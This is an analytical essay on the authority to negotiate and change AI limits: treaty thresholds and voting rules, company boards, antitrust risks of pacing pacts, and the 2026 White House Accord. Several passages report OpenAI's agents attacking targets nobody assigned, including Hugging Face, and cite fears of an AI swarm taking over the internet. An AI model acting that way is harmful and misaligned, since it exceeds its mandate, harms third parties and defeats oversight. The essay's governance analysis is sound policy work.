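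By the end of the summit, Guterres was asking for less. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as asking governments "to begin discussions" on the framework. The summit was only meant to identify principles and methods that countries could adapt, not to adopt a treaty or binding rules. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres did not assume one model would suit everyone.

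The secretary-general can propose a negotiation but cannot instruct any government to take part, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The 2025 resolution gives nobody a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The closest thing to one is the instruction to the second Dialogue's co-chairs to seek common understandings. Their consultations among governments cover only priorities and inform a decision that others will make.

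The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins that September. Guterres's deadline falls two months later. Governments could turn some common understandings into a political declaration by then. Camelli and de Mooij want them to go further and negotiate a "roadmap" with annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Governments would first have to agree to start that negotiation.

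A treaty would take longer. The Assembly can create a committee to negotiate one, and it doesn't need consensus to do so. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee on a cybercrime convention, and it adopted the finished convention in December 2024. A similar vote on AI could produce a mandate quickly, but the countries that build frontier models might vote against it, and a treaty without them would achieve little.

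### Changing the terms after signature

Any technical limits governments agree on will soon go out of date. Many proposals cap the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. If the trend continued, developers could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with less than 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, and they would not need permission.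 The draft also restricts research on algorithms to slow the trend, but Scher and colleagues still expect the limits to need revision.

Somebody must therefore have the authority to change the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review it at least once a year and as often as every couple of months. If every party had to ratify every change, they could not update the threshold even once a year.

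Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an executive council, and a technical body under a director-general would run the agreement day to day. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. Each member would also have a general veto over the technical body's decisions, though the draft leaves unclear whether either could use it during the 30 days. Only the council could amend the agreement, and it would have to do so by consensus. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

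The council has only two members because Scher and colleagues want it to act quickly. Two members with independent minimum terms are far more likely to agree unanimously than 27. But every other party would have to accept in advance whatever the United States and China later decided. The council could admit more members, but each addition would slow it somewhat.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would give experts at national AI safety institutes the power to set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. The institutes would also audit models above the threshold. If they find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments should make sure that its development pauses.

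A network of national institutes could be the quickest arrangement of all, but the recommendations do not include a voting rule for institutes that disagree. Each institute answers to its own government, so the network would have several principals. If the British institute judged a model too dangerous and its American counterpart did not, the treaty would need a way to decide between them. China would also have to choose which of its bodies would represent it.

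Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) focuses more on how limits end. It surveys past agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none specified conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. The paper recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

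The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Finke assumes that the parties are China and the members of NATO, 33 governments in all. If each had an independent 10% chance of objecting to the proposed conditions, there would be about a 3% chance that all 33 would accept them. Finke suggests, however, that the consent of a smaller group of parties could be enough.

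Requiring consensus has opposite effects in the two proposals. The MIRI agreement has no end date, so its limits stay in place if the council deadlocks. Finke's limit expires, so a deadlock would end it. A government that wants to resume unrestricted development would have to persuade the council under the MIRI agreement, but under Finke's proposal it would only have to prolong the disagreement until the limit expires. As Meunier argues about trade, unanimity protects whatever happens when nobody agrees, so the choice of default matters as much as the voting rule.

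### What existing bodies can decide

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states, which elect an executive council of 41. Wasil and colleagues note that the council generally decides by a two-thirds majority. With the 10% floors used earlier, all 41 members would approve a text only about 1% of the time, but at least two-thirds of them almost always would.

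The default also matters in the OPCW's rules on surprise inspections. When one member accuses another of cheating and requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats silence as consent for technical changes to its lists of controlled chemicals. If the council recommends a change and no member state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If one objects, the full conference decides. Even so, the first change to the lists was slow. After an attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018, the members added such agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI models' time horizons would double about seven times in 27 months.

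The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, takes every decision by consensus. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its membership to impede updates to the shared control lists. The other members cannot expel Russia, because that would also need consensus, so some have introduced new controls outside the arrangement. The arrangement is still in place, but its members' control lists have become less uniform.

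| Arrangement | Who can change technical terms | If they cannot agree | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The director-general for 30 days, then the United States and China together | The old limit returns | 12 months, and the country gives up its large chip clusters |
| Conditional treaty | National AI safety institutes | No rule proposed | None proposed |
| Finke's proposal | The parties, on a new organisation's advice | The limit ends after five years | 4 months |
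| Chemical Weapons Convention | The council recommends, and silence for 90 days approves | The full conference decides | 90 days |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | All members by consensus | The lists stay the same | Members are free to set their own controls |

### Speed, consent and the right to leave

The main argument for a powerful technical body is that a late decision may be useless. If a new training method made a 10²³ FLOP model dangerous, developers could train many such models while governments consulted their cabinets. Scher and colleagues point out that progress can come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. Governments could approve a formula once that lowered the threshold by two-thirds each year, but it would only handle steady progress, not a jump like that.

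The argument for consent is partly about legitimacy, since a lower threshold could cost a country billions of dollars in abandoned projects. It is also about compliance. The technical body has no police, so governments would have to enforce the threshold, and a government that never agreed to it may enforce it badly.

Tightening and relaxing a limit can follow different rules. A country can often recover the time and money lost to a mistaken tightening, but a mistaken relaxation may lead to a model that nobody can recall. This favours letting experts tighten a limit at once, within a range that the treaty sets, and keeping the change unless governments vote to reverse it. Governments would have to approve any relaxation. The MIRI draft does this only in part, because its emergency changes lapse if either council member does nothing for 30 days. That rule protects Washington and Beijing from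 an overcautious official but also rewards delay.

Countries' rights to object and to leave limit how a body can use its powers. An objection can either block a change for everyone or exempt only the country that objects. Exemptions let the other countries go ahead with the change, but they work poorly for AI. If one country could keep the old threshold, developers might move their training there, and the other countries would have accepted the new threshold without any benefit.

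The right to leave constrains a technical body less directly. Suppose a new limit costs a country $100 million a month, and leaving would cost it $900 million in sanctions and lost trade. The country has to obey during the notice period either way, so leaving pays only if it expects the limit to last more than nine months beyond that. It would therefore put up with the limit for 13 months under Finke's four months' notice, or 21 months under 12 months' notice. A technical body that wants to keep the country in the treaty has to stay within those bounds, even if the treaty allows it to go further.

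Finke chose a four-month notice period because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built out a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement began catching up, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. But the short notice also lets any member undo several years of joint restraint in four months.

Under the MIRI draft, a country that leaves must first remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The remaining parties could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against it if they had credible evidence it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think such barriers are necessary because one withdrawal could restart the race. But the barriers also remove most of the protection that the right to leave normally gives countries without a vote. A government outside the executive council would be giving Washington and Beijing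 authority it could not safely take back, so it would have good reason to demand a seat before signing.

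## Who can commit an AI company, and what competitors may negotiate together

Most of the limits in these proposals would apply to companies, which have begun discussing limits of their own. A company's negotiators also act for a principal. If a chief executive offers a rival or a government 50 days of testing, the other side needs to know who could withdraw the offer.

### Who decides inside the company

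A board of directors normally leaves daily business to the chief executive. An ordinary contract the chief executive signs usually binds the company, even if the board had privately forbidden it, unless the other side knew about the prohibition. Article 47 of the Vienna Convention similarly protects a government's treaty partners. But pausing the training of a new model for months is not ordinary business, so a careful partner would ask to see the board's approval.

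Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets a company pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The companies' own documents describe different lines of authority:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | A Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority, and stockholders elect the rest | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them | Alphabet's stockholders, with its two founders holding about half of the votes |
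| Who can hold back a model on safety grounds | Management and the board | Management, or the foundation's safety and security committee | Google DeepMind's management, or Alphabet's |
| Who could change this arrangement | A large enough majority of stockholders, even without the trustees' consent | The foundation, within terms it agreed with two state attorneys general | Alphabet's management and board |

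Owning shares in a developer does not always bring authority over it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI. That stake was slightly larger than the foundation's when OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. But the foundation, unlike Microsoft, can dismiss the company's directors, so it alone is their principal. In practice, the foundation was largely supervising itself, because nearly the same people sat on its board and the company's.

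Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their main power is to choose directors, and they cannot sign or veto a testing agreement. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can promise only what Alphabet allows. DeepMind spent years asking for more legal independence after Google bought it in 2014, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

### Duties to shareholders

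Directors also have a legal (fiduciary) duty to act carefully and loyally for the company and its stockholders. The law firm Holland & Knight lists this duty among the risks companies should consider before joining a pacing agreement.

Suppose 50 days of testing would cost a developer $2 billion in sales. Alphabet's directors could accept this if they believed a disaster would cost the company more, and courts rarely overrule informed directors who have no conflict of interest. They would have more trouble defending a delay they admitted was bad for stockholders even in the long run. Anthropic's directors may weigh the $2 billion against the company's public purpose and the people its models affect. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission when deciding on safety and security. On paper, OpenAI's board therefore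 has the most freedom to accept a costly delay.

When a Delaware public benefit corporation lists its stock, smaller investors can sue over how it balances its aims. Stockholders who sue must normally own at least 2% of the company together, but once it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. On 1 December 2026 a conservative blog reported that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026)), which would make a 2% stake worth $30 billion. An investor could use this right to challenge a costly pause, or to argue that the directors had neglected safety. Either suit would be hard to win, but a board may still want to avoid one.

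Investors can also sue listed companies over misleading announcements, so company lawyers have a reason to change "we will pause" to "we may pause".

### Promises that a company can rewrite

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

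That argument may be correct, and Anthropic broke no contract. But the decision shows how little a partner can rely on such a promise. Anthropic's board could approve the change after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company had to consent. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to drop the pause and also made the pause more valuable to everyone else, so the company was most likely to abandon the promise when it mattered most. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had a similar weakness, because it let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

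Companies sometimes slow down without having promised to. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A rival or government could not have counted on either delay beforehand or objected if it had ended early.

### The deal to test each other's models

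A contract with another company is harder to rewrite. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to signing one in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on 21 September. The South Korean broadcaster SBS gives the terms in its account of that report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have let each company search the other's models for weaknesses and hidden dangers through the software interface that customers use. It would have covered only models already on sale, and neither company could have kept the other's data.

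Lawyers for both companies were working on the final terms early in 2026. A person who knew about the talks was unsure whether they had finished before the July attack, and both companies declined to comment. Some outlets wrote in September as though the negotiations were continuing, but The Information placed them earlier in the year and reported that the companies had only come close to a deal. As far as is publicly known, they never completed it.

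The companies had already done something similar in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and they published the results. A contract would have turned this one-off exercise into an obligation. Agreeing to it would have required little authority inside either company, since the reported terms did not limit training or require anyone to delay a release after a bad result.

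Broader deals may be difficult if even this modest one failed, though nobody has explained publicly why it stalled. Ehsan suggests two possible reasons. First, a rival that can question a model freely could use the answers to train a cheaper copy, and a ban on keeping data would be hard to check. Second, a written warning from a rival could be expensive for the developer later. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, argued that if a company released a model after such a warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". A developer can avoid creating this evidence against itself by avoiding outside testing. A law requiring every developer to accept testing would remove that advantage.

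The deal would probably not have prevented the July attack, because it covered only released models and about 95% of the agents involved ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight. Musk proposed in September that competitors review one another's models before release. These reviews would catch more problems, but they would also show each developer what its rivals were about to sell.

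### A proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. The essay does not ask developers to stop training. It proposes three steps:

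- Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

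Anthropic had the authority to adopt the first step alone and did so immediately. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds this promise credible because it requires the company to give up money, confidentiality and freedom. The other two steps would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the newspaper treats them as demands rather than commitments.

The second step needs rivals' consent and, for some kinds of limit, government help. A footnote in the essay suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A waiver would let competitors negotiate subjects that antitrust law might otherwise put off limits. Holland & Knight explain that developers could limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a developer whose model could break into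 software at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before continuing.

Rival chief executives replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should pace frontier development and promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed "variations" of the plan. Only Altman's promise about evaluators was specific, and OpenAI could keep it without anyone else's agreement.

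Altman added that OpenAI would not wait for Congress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman distinguishes pacing from stopping. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and did not think they needed a waiver. These talks seem to have been about safety measures, not a joint limit on progress, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

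### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements in restraint of trade, but courts interpret this to cover only unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how this applies to AI developers.

A plaintiff has to show an agreement. If Google delays a model because a test found a danger, it hasn't agreed with anyone, even if OpenAI then delays one too. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies said and did, even if nothing was written or signed.

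If there was an agreement, the court looks at its subject. Competitors who fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output usually break the law "per se", so the court does not ask whether the agreement did any good. A promise by several developers to hold back new models looks much like a restriction on output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

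A safety purpose may not protect a pacing agreement from antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not overrule that decision. Amodei similarly argues for pacing on the grounds that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. Developers would have a better chance of defending an agreement if they persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason. Courts have sometimes applied it when they had little experience of a type of agreement, or when a product could not exist without cooperation between competitors.

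Conversations between competitors can be legally risky even if nobody promises anything. If developers tell one another their release dates, prices or training plans, each can slow down, confident that the others will too, and a court may treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement. Comparing how long a test takes to find a dangerous capability is much safer. But negotiators could hardly bargain over a 50-day delay without revealing something about when they planned to release their next models.

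Government officials cannot remove all of this risk by choosing not to prosecute. State attorneys general can sue, and so can customers and competitors, who may recover three times their losses.

### Four versions of a pause

The risk depends on how a pause works. Under the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, when a model fails a test, its developer stops training it and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. Felstead assesses the four versions they discussed:

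| Version | Who decides to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause when a test is failed | High, because courts may treat it as a restriction on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when told that anyone's model has failed | Considerable, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
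| Pausing requirements | A law or regulator | None for obeying the law |

Separate contracts with an auditor do not necessarily remove the antitrust risk. American courts found in the 2010s that Apple had organised an illegal conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple. An auditor that made one developer pause because another's model had failed could play a similar role.

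OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, which might turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. Such an agreement may never arise, because the charter gives no fixed test for when the promise applies.

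### What existing law shelters

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of triple that amount. The act probably covers joint work on safety tests, but it excludes certain agreements that restrict the supply of products, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause. He suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time and are open to review.

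The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further, but only for exchanges of information about cyber threats, which it exempted from antitrust law. In 2025, the Law Reform Institute, an American research group, drafted a similar exemption to address the risks of frontier models. It would cover sharing information and providing assistance, but it is unclear whether it would cover a promise to stop training.

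Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department can decline to answer or change its mind later, and its answer does not prevent private suits. In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Even those guidelines would have given the leading developers little certainty, because one of their safe zones covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another required at least three independent research efforts outside the group.

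### The consumers' suit and the "moat"

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

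The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Its weak point is the claim that the companies made an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors, and the statement "Dario is right" doesn't specify any limit that SpaceXAI would accept. Lehane's statement that three of the companies had been talking for weeks helps the plaintiffs more, but he said the talks were about safety. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something, for example by paying the same price for a weaker model.

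The case is less than three months old, so it shows more about the legal risk than about what the law allows. Amodei publicly asked for permission to negotiate, and within a week the request was part of a claim for damages. Company lawyers have good reason to want other executives to say less, which would make it harder for the public to see what competitors are discussing.

The Trump administration has objected for a different reason. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, because he thought the companies wanted barriers against new competitors ("sure sounds like moat digging") (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

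Only Congress can grant a full exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one, and in September Bloomberg reported that it had become part of the annual defence bill. It would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal their data. As described, it would not let them agree on a limit. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for laws that would require testing, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. If Congress imposed such a limit, developers could obey it without an exemption.

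### Who should hold the authority?

Competitors that want a common limit have several ways to divide the work of negotiating it:

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who decides that a model has reached it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | The developers | Each developer, or whoever their contract names | Greatest antitrust risk |
| Industry body | Its members, through a common agent | The body or its members | Members can refuse or leave |
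| Outside evaluator | The developers or a government, in advance | The evaluator | Mistakes and conflicts of interest |
| Government convenor | Officials, after hearing the developers | A public agency or an evaluator it appoints | Needs a government that wants to do it |

Direct talks allow the most detailed bargains because the negotiators know what a delay would cost their companies and can commit their own engineers. Such talks also have the fewest safeguards for anyone who is absent. A small developer or a customer would learn about a 50-day rule only after the largest companies had agreed on it.

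The Frontier Model Forum is an existing industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement on sharing information between members. Felstead thinks a forum suits general principles and some exchange of information, while direct contracts between developers can contain firmer commitments. The forum is an agent whose members are its collective principal, so it can become as cautious as the most reluctant of them. Musk's company was not a member in 2025, so the forum could not have represented it.

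Developers have also discussed creating a new standards body. Altman told employees that developers would have to do this without relying on the American government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The 1993 act, which since 2004 has covered organisations that develop standards, could give such a body some protection, but that protection doesn't cover the companies taking part. A standard describing how to run a test would therefore be much safer for them than one stating how long everyone must wait before releasing a model.

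An outside evaluator can settle the most contentious fact, whether a model has crossed a threshold, without developers having to show one another their unreleased models. In October Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the evaluation organisation, would have the access it had promised. But checking one company's promises requires less authority than stopping an entire industry. Suppose four developers each submit three safe models a year, and the evaluator wrongly fails 5% of them. If one failure makes everyone pause, the chance of at least one mistaken pause a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Requiring a second test before the other developers had to stop would reduce this risk.

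The evaluator may also be biased. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, because one of METR's funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. These ties do not show that either evaluator would give a false result, but competitors might reasonably refuse to pause on the word of an evaluator Anthropic had chosen. The companies could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting a public agency appoint the evaluator.

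Talks between AI companies carry the least antitrust risk when a government convenes them. Companies may jointly ask for a law, even one that would hurt other companies. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. The government has not settled whether the same power could cover a slowdown in AI. The White House has shown that it can convene developers, having brought six together for its September accord.

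### Would a waiver protect safety or a cartel?

The best argument for a waiver is that developers need a promise they can enforce. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a race that no company wants to be alone in leaving. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to test for 50 days or rush. If both test, each gains 6, and if both rush, each gains 3. If only one tests, it gains nothing and the other gains 9. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both tested than if they both rushed.

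A contract with a penalty of more than 3 would fix this. Rushing while the other tested would then bring less than 6, and rushing while the other rushed would bring less than 0. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract if doing so would carry out an illegal restraint of trade. Without a waiver, the developers might therefore be unable to enforce the penalty, and could owe their customers triple damages for agreeing to it. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

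Lehane argues against an antitrust waiver on the grounds that companies already cooperate on safety. Airlines do so, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also thinks most joint testing and incident reporting would survive a legal challenge, and argues that policymakers already have the tools to reassure companies. Outside evaluators can start work without any agreement between competitors, and a legislature that wants a pause can order one. On this view, a waiver would add only the power to negotiate a slowdown privately, which is the power that most needs public control.

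Critics who fear a cartel point to the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and asks why the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that costly safety rules would crush start-ups, which cannot spread the expense over as many customers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites economist George Stigler's theory that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. The concern about the companies' interests applies even if Amodei is sincere, because an agreement can make models safer and also protect the companies' profits.

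The argument for an antitrust waiver is strong only when developers negotiate enforceable limits among themselves. They probably don't need a waiver to exchange safety tests, and they certainly don't need one to obey a law. But the cartel objection is also strongest against limits that developers set themselves, so Congress has the most reason to distrust these agreements.

A waiver would be a mandate, with Congress as the principal and the developers as its agents, but Congress would not know which way the developers were biased. Suppose a model needs 30 days of testing. Developers racing for customers might agree on 10, and developers that wanted to keep selling their old models might agree on 60. Congress would need both a floor and a cap, as Laussel and Long found for politicians whose bias could run in either direction. It could allow delays of 20 to 40 days after a failed test, require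 the developers to publish their reasons, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. It could also make the waiver expire after a year, so that the developers would have to show how they had used the extra time before Congress renewed it.

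## Dividing the negotiation between governments and companies

Even with a waiver from Congress, American developers could not promise other countries that the United States would share intelligence or limit its military systems. The government could promise this, but it may lack the legal power to make developers keep promises about their models.

Suppose the United States promises other governments that six developers will each test new models for 50 days, although no law requires it. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In Putnam's terms, the developers are ratifiers, and the United States could easily break its promise without meaning to.

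### Four divisions of labour

Governments and companies could divide the work in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | Who can veto | Who answers for a breach | Whose interests are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments negotiate and companies advise | Governments, and any legislature that must approve | The government, even if a company caused the breach | Companies and groups that officials do not consult |
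| Both sign | Each signatory, but only for itself | Each signatory, for its own promises | States and companies that stay out |
| Companies agree first and governments adopt the result | Any company whose consent the others need, then the government | Nobody in law until a government adopts the terms, then the company | Absent rivals, customers and other countries |
| Governments authorise an expert body to settle technical terms | Governments when they set its powers, then the body | The company to the body, and the body to the governments | Countries with few experts, and people who would weigh the risks differently |

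Companies that only advise have no formal veto, but they can withhold information or make a rule hard to carry out. The planned US-China incident channel faces this risk because many incidents would begin inside a company.

When a government and a company both sign an agreement, it can be unclear which of them is responsible if it isn't carried out. For example, if the government promises to evaluate a model and the company that developed it promises to provide access to the model, each can blame the other when no evaluation takes place.

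Letting companies agree first is quick and gives officials a text that the industry accepts, but officials may never see the terms the industry rejected. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July and eight more in September as a stopgap while it prepared regulation, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

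The Trump administration has considered both strong and weak forms of expert body. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which summarises a Politico report, describes a plan for a body that would test advanced models before release. The plan was based on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that can fine or expel American stockbrokers and answers to a federal regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to it in an August call with Trump. The investor David Sacks instead proposed a voluntary association like Hollywood's trade group, and Elon Musk favoured that approach.

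### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is closest to the third arrangement, in which companies agree first. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the accord to Zuckerberg. The idea came from his conversation with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at the state dinner for Xi five days before the accord. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win them over, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

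President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the result, which has only about 300 words. It lists four controls for each company:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
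- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Hiscott and Hendrycks think this could matter most if it serves as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted, though only Congress can grant a full exemption. They find that the four controls add little to what developers had already promised.

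The accord describes what companies "should" do, but it also includes a promise, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes as "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties or deadlines.

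The auditor is also in a weak position because it reports to a committee of the company's own board, which makes the company it examines its principal. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the four controls lets one company inspect another. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise (WSVN, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but he did not explain what powers it would have.

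Other laws might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised an outside audit and never had one could face a similar case. But the promises are worded so generally that a company could satisfy them with a very light audit.

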